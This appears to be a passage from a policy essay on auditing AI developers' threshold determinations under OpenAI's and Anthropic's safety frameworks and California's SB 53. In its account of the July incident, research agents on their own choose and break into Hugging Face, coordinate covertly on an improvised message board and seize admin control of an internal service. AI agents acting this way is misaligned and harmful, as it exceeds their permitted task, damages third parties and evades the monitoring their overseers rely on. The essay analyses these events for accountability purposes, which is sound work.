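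The technical report gives some support to Johnston's doubt. On 19 July, agents attacked the Linux kernel, but they adapted a published exploit for a known flaw. The unknown flaws OpenAI describes were mostly in Artifactory and Hugging Face's own systems, which are hardly "many" critical systems. On the disclosed evidence, the research model did not clearly pass the zero-day test.

The case under the novel-attack test is much stronger. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had a set of test problems, and they chose the target, found a way in and carried out the attack. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", wording close to its own definition. It had already written in July that the incident showed advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems".

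OpenAI could still object that Hugging Face was not a fully hardened target, because the agents started with 14 users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. However, those credentials gave only ordinary users' access, and the agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get further.

The other objection is that a group of agents carried out the attack, while the definition concerns what a model can do. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". But the framework commits OpenAI to testing models with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of them. An attacker could also run many copies of a model, so the group's achievements should count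 under the definition.

The agents ran with reduced safeguards, but that doesn't help OpenAI, because the framework calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. These tests are meant to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the Critical definition. It promised a thorough investigation, and on 28 July added that it would then review the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. Records of that review would be the best evidence of what OpenAI concluded about the research model. A reviewer would also want to know how far one agent could get without the message board. METR and Redwood Research investigated why the agents behaved as they did, not whether the model had reached a threshold.

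### Did OpenAI halt development?

Even if the research model was Critical, OpenAI breached its commitment only if it failed to halt development. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the attack. By 23 July, it reported having shut down all work on the family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. If the duty to halt began when OpenAI learned of the attack, the company acted within days.

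But there had been earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. The cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

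When OpenAI's duty began depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a Critical capability itself, the duty began as soon as the model had that capability, whether or not anyone knew. If the trigger is OpenAI's determination, the duty may never have begun for this model. If OpenAI had a duty to judge reasonably, a reviewer would have to decide whether a competent assessor should have suspected a Critical capability by 5 July. Taking over one internal service is much weaker evidence of such a capability than breaking into another company, so a reviewer could fault OpenAI's security response without finding that it had misjudged whether the model had reached the threshold.

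On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might be Critical. It paused many workloads but let some training and evaluation continue under its strictest security requirements. The framework doesn't specify whether a model that *may* be Critical must be treated as Critical. If OpenAI had followed the precautionary default it used for GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to halt Astra's development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

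OpenAI could answer that its new requirements were those safeguards, in which case it was free to continue. Its 18 August post described the requirements in some detail but did not call them a Critical standard. A dated internal document that set such a standard and showed which Astra workloads met it would largely settle the question.

News coverage made the distinction harder to follow. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 25 August that OpenAI had said Astra "hit" a critical threshold, but by then OpenAI had said only that Astra might have done so.

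According to the same article, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. This would cover the stage when the July attack occurred. It would also create a record of when a developer first had reason to worry, the evidence a reviewer of this dispute would most want.

The attack also revived the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston told Nolan that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI can no longer rely on its reading of the clause to justify not having those safeguards for such a model. OpenAI might reply that only a small number of its staff used the research model, so there was no "large-scale internal deployment". That reply would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack. But Sol's part was much smaller,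 so it is weaker evidence of its autonomy.

### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

The last dispute is about OpenAI's governance framework, which has been its SB 53 framework since May. In it, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

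According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The cards also had no sections for the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI did report results under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating.

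The Midas Project argues that OpenAI failed to follow rules it chose for itself, and accuses the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times this year. Its main concern is loss of control, a category that covers models people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, so its ratings can't make up for the omission, which came soon after OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test.

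OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach. This suggests OpenAI would argue that the results it published under the framework are the promised "details".

That defence works fairly well for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the top two tiers match High and Critical, a reader can infer that Astra belongs in the top cyber tier. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulating people, so critics can't reasonably expect a rating there.

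OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive and evade oversight. Here the company can't easily argue that using the tiers was impracticable, because it states in the same framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. Its best argument is that it calls the tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement. A system card's results on self-improvement or deceptive behaviour might also count as details of an assessment, even if the card doesn't assign a tier.

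Forlini writes that OpenAI will assess each new model in four categories and assign a tier in each, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is. The framework allows for cases in which tiers are not appropriate or practicable, and OpenAI's promise to publish details of the assessments does not mention tiers. A critic can easily show that a system card omits the tiers, but must still argue that OpenAI promised to include them.

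Much of the evidence is public. Anyone can check whether the three system cards, or other reports published at launch, contain any real assessment of loss of control. If they do, OpenAI probably kept its promise, though unhelpfully. If they don't, the missing assessment would be a more serious failure than a missing label. OpenAI's internal model reports could then show whether it assessed the risk without publishing the details or didn't assess it at all, each of which would break a different promise.

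In September the company still held its position. It could easily end much of the argument by publishing, for each of the three models, either a tier for loss of control or an explanation of why it hadn't assigned one.

### Comparing the four

The four disputes differ in whether the parties contest the commitment's condition or the missing action, and in who has the evidence.

| Dispute | Is the condition met? | Is the promised action missing? | Who holds the decisive evidence? |
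|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes on the better reading of the text | Yes, by OpenAI's own account of its monitoring | Mostly the public |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Probably | Unknown, since Google says that it ran extra tests | Google |
| Critical level, research model | Probably, under the novel-attack test | Not after late July, and unclear before then | OpenAI |
| Risk tiers | Yes, OpenAI launched the models | The tiers are missing, but OpenAI may not have promised to publish them | Mostly the public |

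The case over GPT-5.3-Codex may be nearer to a proven breach than the dispute over risk tiers. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring was inadequate, and the remaining question is mainly how to read a public table. The dispute over tiers begins with the most easily verified fact, because anyone can see what a document omits, but the promise to publish "details" is vaguer and gives OpenAI more room to argue that it complied.

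In the other two disputes, a critic could be right about the wording on every point and still not show a breach. Google may have run the right tests in time, and OpenAI did shut down its research model. Calvin's question about the missing system card justified asking Google for evidence, but the answer depends on the company's dated internal records.

Both OpenAI and Google also offered a narrow reading of their own text when they released a model or after someone objected. Such a reading is sometimes sincere, since people often discover an ambiguity only when they apply a rule, but a company that had missed a requirement and wanted an excuse would offer the same reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and the same approach would be fair here, because the developer can fix its wording at any time and outsiders can't. A developer would deserve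 more trust if it published its interpretation before it knew which model would benefit.

These cases are not a representative sample of how developers use their judgment. They became disputes because something was visible to the public: a note in a system card, a surprising benchmark score, an attack on another company, or a missing rating. If a developer wrongly concluded that a model was below a threshold and published only one confident sentence saying so, critics might have nothing to dispute.

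## What a written record must contain for a judgment to be checked

If a developer has to write down its reasoning, critics can dispute that reasoning even if the developer keeps full control over the decision. This requirement is stricter than a pure judgment clause but more flexible than a numerical trigger. The developer can still weigh all the evidence, and a reviewer can later compare its conclusion with what it knew. A duty to judge reasonably depends on such a record, because nobody can fairly call a conclusion unreasonable without seeing the reasons for it.

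OpenAI's sentence about o3 and o4-mini recorded only a conclusion. To check that conclusion, a reviewer would also need the evidence OpenAI considered, the assumptions it made, its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, any dissent, and the findings that would have led it to a different conclusion.

### Evidence, assumptions and reasoning

The evidence should include results that count against the judgment and the known weaknesses of the tests. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company had already disclosed this in an internal report, and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the model. A reviewer who disagreed would know which tests to run again.

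Assumptions are harder to record because developers often don't notice they are making them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, find two such assumptions in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to test its models as often as needed, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. In their view, OpenAI was assuming that a model with 1.5 times the effective compute could not suddenly become dangerous. OpenAI also assumed that its tests would draw out every relevant ability.

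They add the words that the developer left out, a method that works on any framework or system card. Where Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for its current models, they insert "we believe". The addition prompts a reader to ask why Anthropic believed it.

The record has to explain how the evidence bears on the exact wording of the threshold, because a change of wording can change the answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, had a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that covered AI that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic revised the threshold in May. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. TNW also reports that Anthropic concluded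 in its August Risk Report that its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

On a plain reading, models like these might have met the old threshold. Anthropic explained that the revised wording better tracks the threat it is worried about, and it may be right. But if it had recorded only that its models were below the threshold, nobody could have seen how much the new wording mattered.

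### Dissent

Anthropic asks its staff for comments on each draft Risk Report, particularly on weak methods and missing evidence. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they decide, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic's list of what a Risk Report must contain does not include these comments, so the public may never learn that anyone objected.

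A useful record of dissent needs to give the dissenters' conclusion and their reasons, preferably in words they wrote before they heard what their managers thought. It doesn't have to name them. Suppose that eight of ten assessors put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, and the other two put it at 60%. The company could honestly report that its experts had determined the model was below the threshold, but a reviewer would want to talk to the two who disagreed.

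### Findings that would overturn the conclusion

When OpenAI accepts the residual risk from a model, it promises to document its justification, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This list of conditions is the most valuable part of a record because it limits what the developer can do later. A developer can write everything else after making its decision, and can then interpret new evidence to fit, because almost any result is compatible with a holistic judgment. If the developer has listed in advance the findings that would overturn its conclusion, and one of them occurs, a reviewer can ask what the developer did next without proving what the model can do.

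Suppose OpenAI had written, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, that its case for treating the model as below Critical would fail if the model helped break into another company's systems without being instructed to. The attack on Hugging Face would have met that condition within weeks. OpenAI might still have concluded that Sol's part was too small to matter, but it would have had to reopen the question and record an answer.

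OpenAI's promise lets the company choose the conditions, so it could choose ones that are very unlikely to occur or so vague that it can always deny they have occurred. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish them. It promises to update its report when the justification has been materially undermined, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model, and serious incidents. These categories are sensible, but a reviewer needs something more specific, such as "an outside tester gets a complete protocol for a listed pathogen past our filters".

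rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This is apparently the lapse behind TNW's headline about 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap. But it would probably have found the gap much sooner if the original record had stated that the rating depended on the classifiers covering all traffic, and had required someone to confirm that coverage every month.

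### The records developers already keep

Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" that a model was safe, rather than wait for evidence that it was dangerous. The company had to make one such case to show that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It had to make another if a model crossed AI R&D-4, which GovAI describes as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For the second, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

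Anthropic's duty to write an affirmative case at the AI R&D-4 threshold applied only if the company judged that a model had crossed it, a weakness shared by every judgment clause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had foreseen this problem when it launched Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a good practice for other developers to follow, because a company that must write a report either way gains less from deciding that a model is below the threshold. Two weeks after the determination, version 3.0 of the policy removed the duty to write an affirmative case at AI R&D-4.

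The Risk Reports introduced in the same version are broader. For each type of threat, Anthropic must set out the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also review cases where it departed from the safeguards described in its previous report, and decisions to use powerful new models internally between reports. It must discuss whether those decisions still "appear reasonable" given what it has learned since. GovAI values the reports because no other frontier company explains its reasons for proceeding in as structured a way, but warns that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

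Risk Reports have two drawbacks as records of a particular determination. First, they appear every three to six months, so Anthropic may release a model months before the next report. It promises a separate analysis at release only if it "determines" that the new model is significantly more capable. Second, Anthropic must describe how it will keep monitoring the risks, but it doesn't have to list the findings that would change its conclusions. OpenAI's promise is stronger on this point.

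A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can challenge a single step. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, allowed general release of a model past a threshold only after a company body had found the safety case adequate. Collman and colleagues object that this requirement covered only the thresholds that Google DeepMind believed the model had reached. If the company wrongly judged a model to be below a threshold, it would not write a safety case about it.

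OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report on each model its governance framework covers. This is its model report under the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI also treats it as its transparency report under SB 53. It contains the results of OpenAI's risk assessments and presumably the justification for accepting the risk, but OpenAI promises the public only "details" of its assessments. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem broadly consistent with what the Code expects, so a developer could use one thorough record for several purposes.

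### One determination, step by step

In the July 2026 system card for its new model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. One part of that threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. How Anthropic reached this conclusion shows which steps in a record are easy to check.

The record must first contain the definition of the threshold, which Anthropic has reworded twice. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point where the company determined that a model could achieve in one year what had taken two at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold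 in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

By July, the threshold had become harder to meet. In April, it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but in version 3.4 this must seem "likely". A footnote also adds a period of at least three model generations, apparently the time the doubling has to last.

Anthropic's evidence used to come largely from tests of research tasks. According to rud.is, the best of these tests are now saturated, meaning models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. *Claude Opus 5*, a critical commentary on the system card, complains that the determination therefore rests on "vibes". Anthropic did cite other evidence, finding that Opus 5 is about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and is not close to replacing its research staff. According to Benzinga's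 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August Risk Report also says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that AI significantly speeds up the company's research, though Anthropic does not yet believe that it doubles the speed.

The inference from slower research to slower progress is fairly sound. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. If so, a smaller gain is even less likely to double it.

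The weaker step is the claim that research is not yet twice as fast. Claude's share of the code doesn't show whether this is true, because people may still spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results. A reviewer would look for Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up, its uncertainty range and how it was calculated. An estimate of 1.2 times would comfortably support the claim, but 1.8 times with a wide range would not. The reviewer would also need a forecast, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

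Anthropic was less sure in August than before, according to rud.is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

According to a November report, a METR study put the speed-up at possibly a factor of two. If Anthropic had written in August that an outside estimate of two or more would reopen its determination, it would be clear what should happen next. Without such a statement, the company can treat the study as one more piece of evidence to weigh.

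### The argument for stating probabilities

Collman and colleagues want developers to go further and put numbers on their judgments. They ask each developer to publish its estimates of the total risk it is creating, how reliable its safeguards are, and how likely its tests are to miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They also ask it to state how much residual risk it will accept and to explain how it arrived at each number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published their essay, but the views in it are the authors' own.

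Collman and colleagues argue that understanding a risk poorly is no reason at all for a developer to leave it out. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments on the ground that the capability was not yet well enough understood. They say Anthropic could have justified the exclusion by arguing that the risk was below a stated percentage. They also point out that NASA often publishes numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

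The usual objection is that the numbers would be guesses and critics would attack them. Collman and colleagues welcome the attacks, because disagreements become more productive once people can see the numbers. They also argue that a very wide range is an honest result when nobody understands a system well. These arguments are mostly convincing, but a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity has a strong incentive to publish a number that is too low. The public may also trust a precise figure more than it should.

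When a developer rates risk in words, readers can't tell how much its estimate has changed from one rating to the next. Anthropic's Opus 5 card rated overall alignment risk, the risk from a model acting on harmful goals of its own, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated it "low". A reader can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it went from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1% to 5%.

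Some of the essay's criticism is out of date. It covers frameworks from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI now estimates probabilities for most of its risk categories, though it still publishes no limit.

### Scoring a developer's confidence

Stated probabilities allow a reviewer to test a developer's judgment over many cases, even when each case on its own is debatable. Suppose that a developer determines 20 times that a model is below a threshold, each time with 90% confidence. If that confidence is justified, about two of the determinations should turn out to be wrong. The chance of exactly k errors is

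C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. Adding the results for six errors and above gives about 1%. A reviewer who found six errors would therefore have good evidence that the developer was overconfident, provided that the errors were independent.

A developer could still be quite overconfident without getting caught. If it were wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as it claimed, it would make six or more errors in only about one in five sets of 20 determinations. At a 30% error rate, it would do so in slightly more than half.

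A reviewer can also compare developers that state different levels of confidence. The Brier score is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the conclusion was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The developer with two errors out of 20 scores 0.09. With six errors it scores 0.25, exactly what it would have got by stating 50% every time.

The determinations may well not be independent, though. The same team usually tests all of a developer's models with similar methods, so one mistake can make many determinations wrong. In the extreme case, all 20 depend on a single assumption, such as that the models are not deliberately underperforming, and that assumption has a 90% chance of being true. The developer's confidence in each determination is then justified, but there is a 90% chance that it makes no errors and a 10% chance that all 20 determinations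 are wrong. A reviewer could not learn much from either result about how well the developer judges probabilities.

Someone also has to discover the errors. Users or researchers may later find that a model could do more than its developer thought, but if nobody checks again, a wrong determination will count as correct.

This method can't be used for catastrophes. If each release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of 20 releases without one would be 99.8%. If the risk were 1 in 100, a hundred times greater, the chance would still be 82%. Twenty safe releases are very weak evidence for the lower estimate, and nobody should wait for a catastrophe to find out. A reviewer can instead score smaller predictions that come true or fail within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a filter or how the next model will score on a test.

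### How a record can mislead

A record is of little use to outsiders if they can't read the parts that matter. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its first Risk Report in February. TNW reports that Anthropic also redacted an incident from the August report, although Claude, given the text to assess, rated the incident important and suggested that Anthropic could publish it in some form. Some redactions are necessary, since a developer can't publish instructions for getting past its own filters. Anthropic now promises to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it, which its April policy did not require.

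That helps only with passages that someone wrote and then removed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, raises the worry that a company may leave things out without any sign of it. A developer could run ten tests and describe only the seven with reassuring results. A list of planned tests, dated before testing began, would expose the omission.

The developer may also decide first and write the reasons afterwards. Lawyers and executives can then make a doubtful decision look well founded, and even honest staff tend to remember the arguments that won. Dating the record helps here too. A developer that wants to keep the record confidential can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, on the day of the decision. If the developer later has to produce the record, anyone can recompute the code to check whether the text has changed. A match would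 prove that the record existed when the hash was published, but not that it was complete or gave the developer's real reasons.

### A judgment clause rewritten

Anthropic's clause on automated research is a good one to rewrite, because it depends entirely on the company's own determination. The part about doubled progress could instead read:

> In the first week of each quarter, and whenever we begin large-scale internal use of a more capable model, we will estimate how many times faster AI is progressing than it would without AI's help, both now and in six months. We will use timed comparisons of staff working with and without AI, the trend in our models' capabilities, and every outside estimate we have received. We will treat the threshold as reached unless we are at least 90% confident that both figures are below two. Within 30 days of starting the estimate, the Responsible Scaling Officer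 will sign and publish a record of the evidence, the assumptions, the reasoning, any dissent, and the findings that would overturn the conclusion. We will mark and explain every redaction. If the officer misses the deadline, or if one of those findings is made, we will treat the threshold as reached until the officer signs and publishes a new record.

Anthropic would still make the judgment. It could decide that the timed comparisons were unreliable, or that an outside estimate was wrong, as long as it gave its reasons. But a reviewer could now prove some breaches, such as leaving METR's estimate out of the record or carrying on as before after the deadline. If Anthropic did nothing, the threshold would count as reached, whereas under the current clause it would count as not reached.

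The precautionary default would sometimes make Anthropic act as if it had crossed a threshold when it had not. This would probably burden it less than a pause would. Under its current policy, its main new duties would be to get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and, if it had a significant lead, to delay as it has promised to do in that case.

The 90% figure is the easiest part to abuse. An officer under pressure could sign for 90% while most of the staff privately thought 60%, and the document would look the same as if they had agreed. If the assessors had written down their own estimates beforehand, the record of dissent would have to include those estimates. The officer would then have to explain the difference or break the commitment by leaving the estimates out.

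## Reviewing a judgment after the fact

A written record only helps if somebody reads it and decides whether the judgment was good enough. Later review is another compromise between a pure judgment clause and a numerical trigger, because the developer decides without a fixed score but a reviewer may later find against it. How demanding the review is depends on the standard of review, which is the question the reviewer has to answer about the judgment.

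### One determination under four standards

Suppose a developer promises strong safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen, and promises that its safety committee will decide before each release whether the model meets that threshold. The developer runs a trial on harmless substitute tasks. Of the 60 novices with the model, 12 succeed, compared with 9 of the 60 without it. The head of the committee signs a finding that the model is below the threshold. The developer releases the model without the safeguards and announces that its trial "ruled out" a doubling.

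A reviewer later obtains the company's files. The head's private messages show that she believed her finding, but the committee met the day after the release. A tester had warned her that the trial used an early version of the model, which refused many requests, and that repeating it would take two weeks. A year later, an outside trial with 1,000 people finds that the released model multiplies novices' success by 1.4 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.8).

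| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Evidence needed | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Did the developer believe its conclusion? | Private messages, drafts, testimony | Pass |
| Procedurally proper | Did it take the steps it had promised? | Dated minutes, test logs, release records | Fail, because the committee met too late |
| Reasonable | Could a competent assessor have concluded this from what the developer knew or could easily have found out? | The full record, and an expert to read it | Fail, because the trial could not support the finding |
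| Correct | Was the model really below the threshold? | New and better tests of the model | Pass |

The finding was unreasonable even without the tester's warning. Novices with the model succeeded 1.33 times as often as those without it. If a of n people succeed in one group and b of m in the other, the usual 95% interval runs from that ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

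Here k is about 2.2, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9. The trial could not rule out a doubling or even a near tripling.

Each successive standard is stricter in that it lets the reviewer replace more of the developer's judgment with their own. But a judgment can fail one standard and pass a stricter one. For example, a careless company can reach the right judgment by luck. A reviewer who asked only whether the judgment was right would clear the company, which would then have no reason to be more careful next time.

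A purely procedural review has the opposite fault, because it can find breaches that hardly matter. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline. The delay had given its staff time to improve the tests, and the company thought the risk was minimal. A reviewer who checked only procedure would still have to report the delay as a breach.

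### How METR reviewed one of Anthropic's judgments

Reviewers have already applied something close to the reasonableness standard. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument for that conclusion.

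Because most of its tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that someone who chose it might put the chance anywhere from zero to almost 50%.

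Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR criticised the follow-up because Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. The summaries METR received gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those five.

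METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during months of public use. In terms of the four standards, the judgment was probably correct, but the published argument didn't show that it was reasonable.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic's judgment was unreasonable, because the company knew more than it published. It privately gave METR more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk. But METR still needed evidence from outside Anthropic before it could agree that the risk was very low. A reviewer should therefore say whether a criticism applies to the published argument or to everything the developer knew.

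METR also handled corrections well. Anthropic planned to fix the misreported survey answer, so METR wrote an updated review without that criticism, but it published the original too. METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. If reviewers published only the updated version, a developer could keep an objection off the record by correcting its report before the review came out.

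### When an opinion can mislead

A developer might object that its determination is an opinion, and that it can't be held at fault for a wrong opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court partly answered this objection in a 2015 securities case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*.

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. They relied on a law that makes a company liable if its registration statement contains a false statement of material fact or omits facts that investors need to avoid being misled.

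The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it accepted that an opinion can make a company liable in three ways. The company may not hold the opinion it states. The opinion may contain a false statement of fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the best because they use a patented technology, but they don't. Or the company may leave out material facts about how it formed the opinion, if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, without having consulted a lawyer, might mislead investors in this way.

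The Court also limited the rule on omissions. Investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence, so a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company may be able to leave out the doubts.

The same three questions work well for a developer's determination. In the hypothetical case, the head of the committee believed her finding, so the company was not lying about its opinion. But its claim that the trial had ruled out a doubling was a false statement of fact. The company also did not mention that it had tested an early version of the model, and any reader would have assumed otherwise. Anthropic's sentence about its survey raises a similar issue because it inaccurately described the evidence for the company's opinion.

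*Omnicare* is only a comparison here, because it protects investors who buy shares and the public cannot use it to challenge a system card. It may soon apply directly to some developers, though. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company submits before selling shares to the public. If Anthropic includes opinions about the safety of its models in that statement, investors who buy the shares could challenge those opinions under *Omnicare*. They would still be suing over their own financial losses rather than the danger to everyone else.

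### The two legal tests in SB 53

SB 53 imposes two duties relevant to a disputed determination. The first requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the duty is only as strict as the terms the developer wrote.

The second duty forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

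A developer must satisfy both parts of that exception, so sincerity alone is not a defence. This makes the second duty stricter than a judgment clause. A developer may have broken the law if it publishes an honest but unreasonable conclusion that its model is safe and that conclusion is materially false.

The exception matters only once somebody has shown that the statement was false or misleading. The company in the hypothetical case was right about its model, so it could probably defend the statement that the model was below the threshold. It would have more trouble defending the claim about its trial, because it had the tester's warning and the figures.

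The rule on statements also applies outside the legal framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but a false statement about catastrophic risk in one of its Risk Reports could still be illegal. Anthropic might reply that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and not as any law defines it, as it explained in a footnote to version 3.0 of the policy. This reply would rarely help, because SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the existential threats that Anthropic gives as an example are far larger.

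Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project can complain but cannot sue. But the law helps preserve the evidence by requiring developers to keep for five years any text they redact from a required document.

No court appears to have interpreted these provisions yet. A court might treat a determination as an opinion and apply something like the *Omnicare* rules, or treat it as an ordinary claim about a product. The law doesn't specify who has to prove that a statement was reasonable. It is also unclear how to count violations, for instance when a developer repeats one misleading sentence in three system cards. A court would also have to decide whether descriptive sentences in a framework, such as "we review", create duties.

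### Who does the reviewing

The reviewers now available differ mainly in what they can see, who chose them, and whether they can challenge the developer's conclusion.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Can it question the judgment? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewer under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | Anthropic selects, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | Yes | Pilot reviews so far |
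| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Records that OpenAI held | Takes no payment, but relies on developers for access | It studied the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's determination | Published in August |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic chose METR but cannot veto its findings | Yes | Began in October |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if necessary | Public authority | Yes | Powers in force since August |
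| Auditors under the White House accord | No clear rules | Promised, without clear rules | No clear rules | Companies have pledged to use them |

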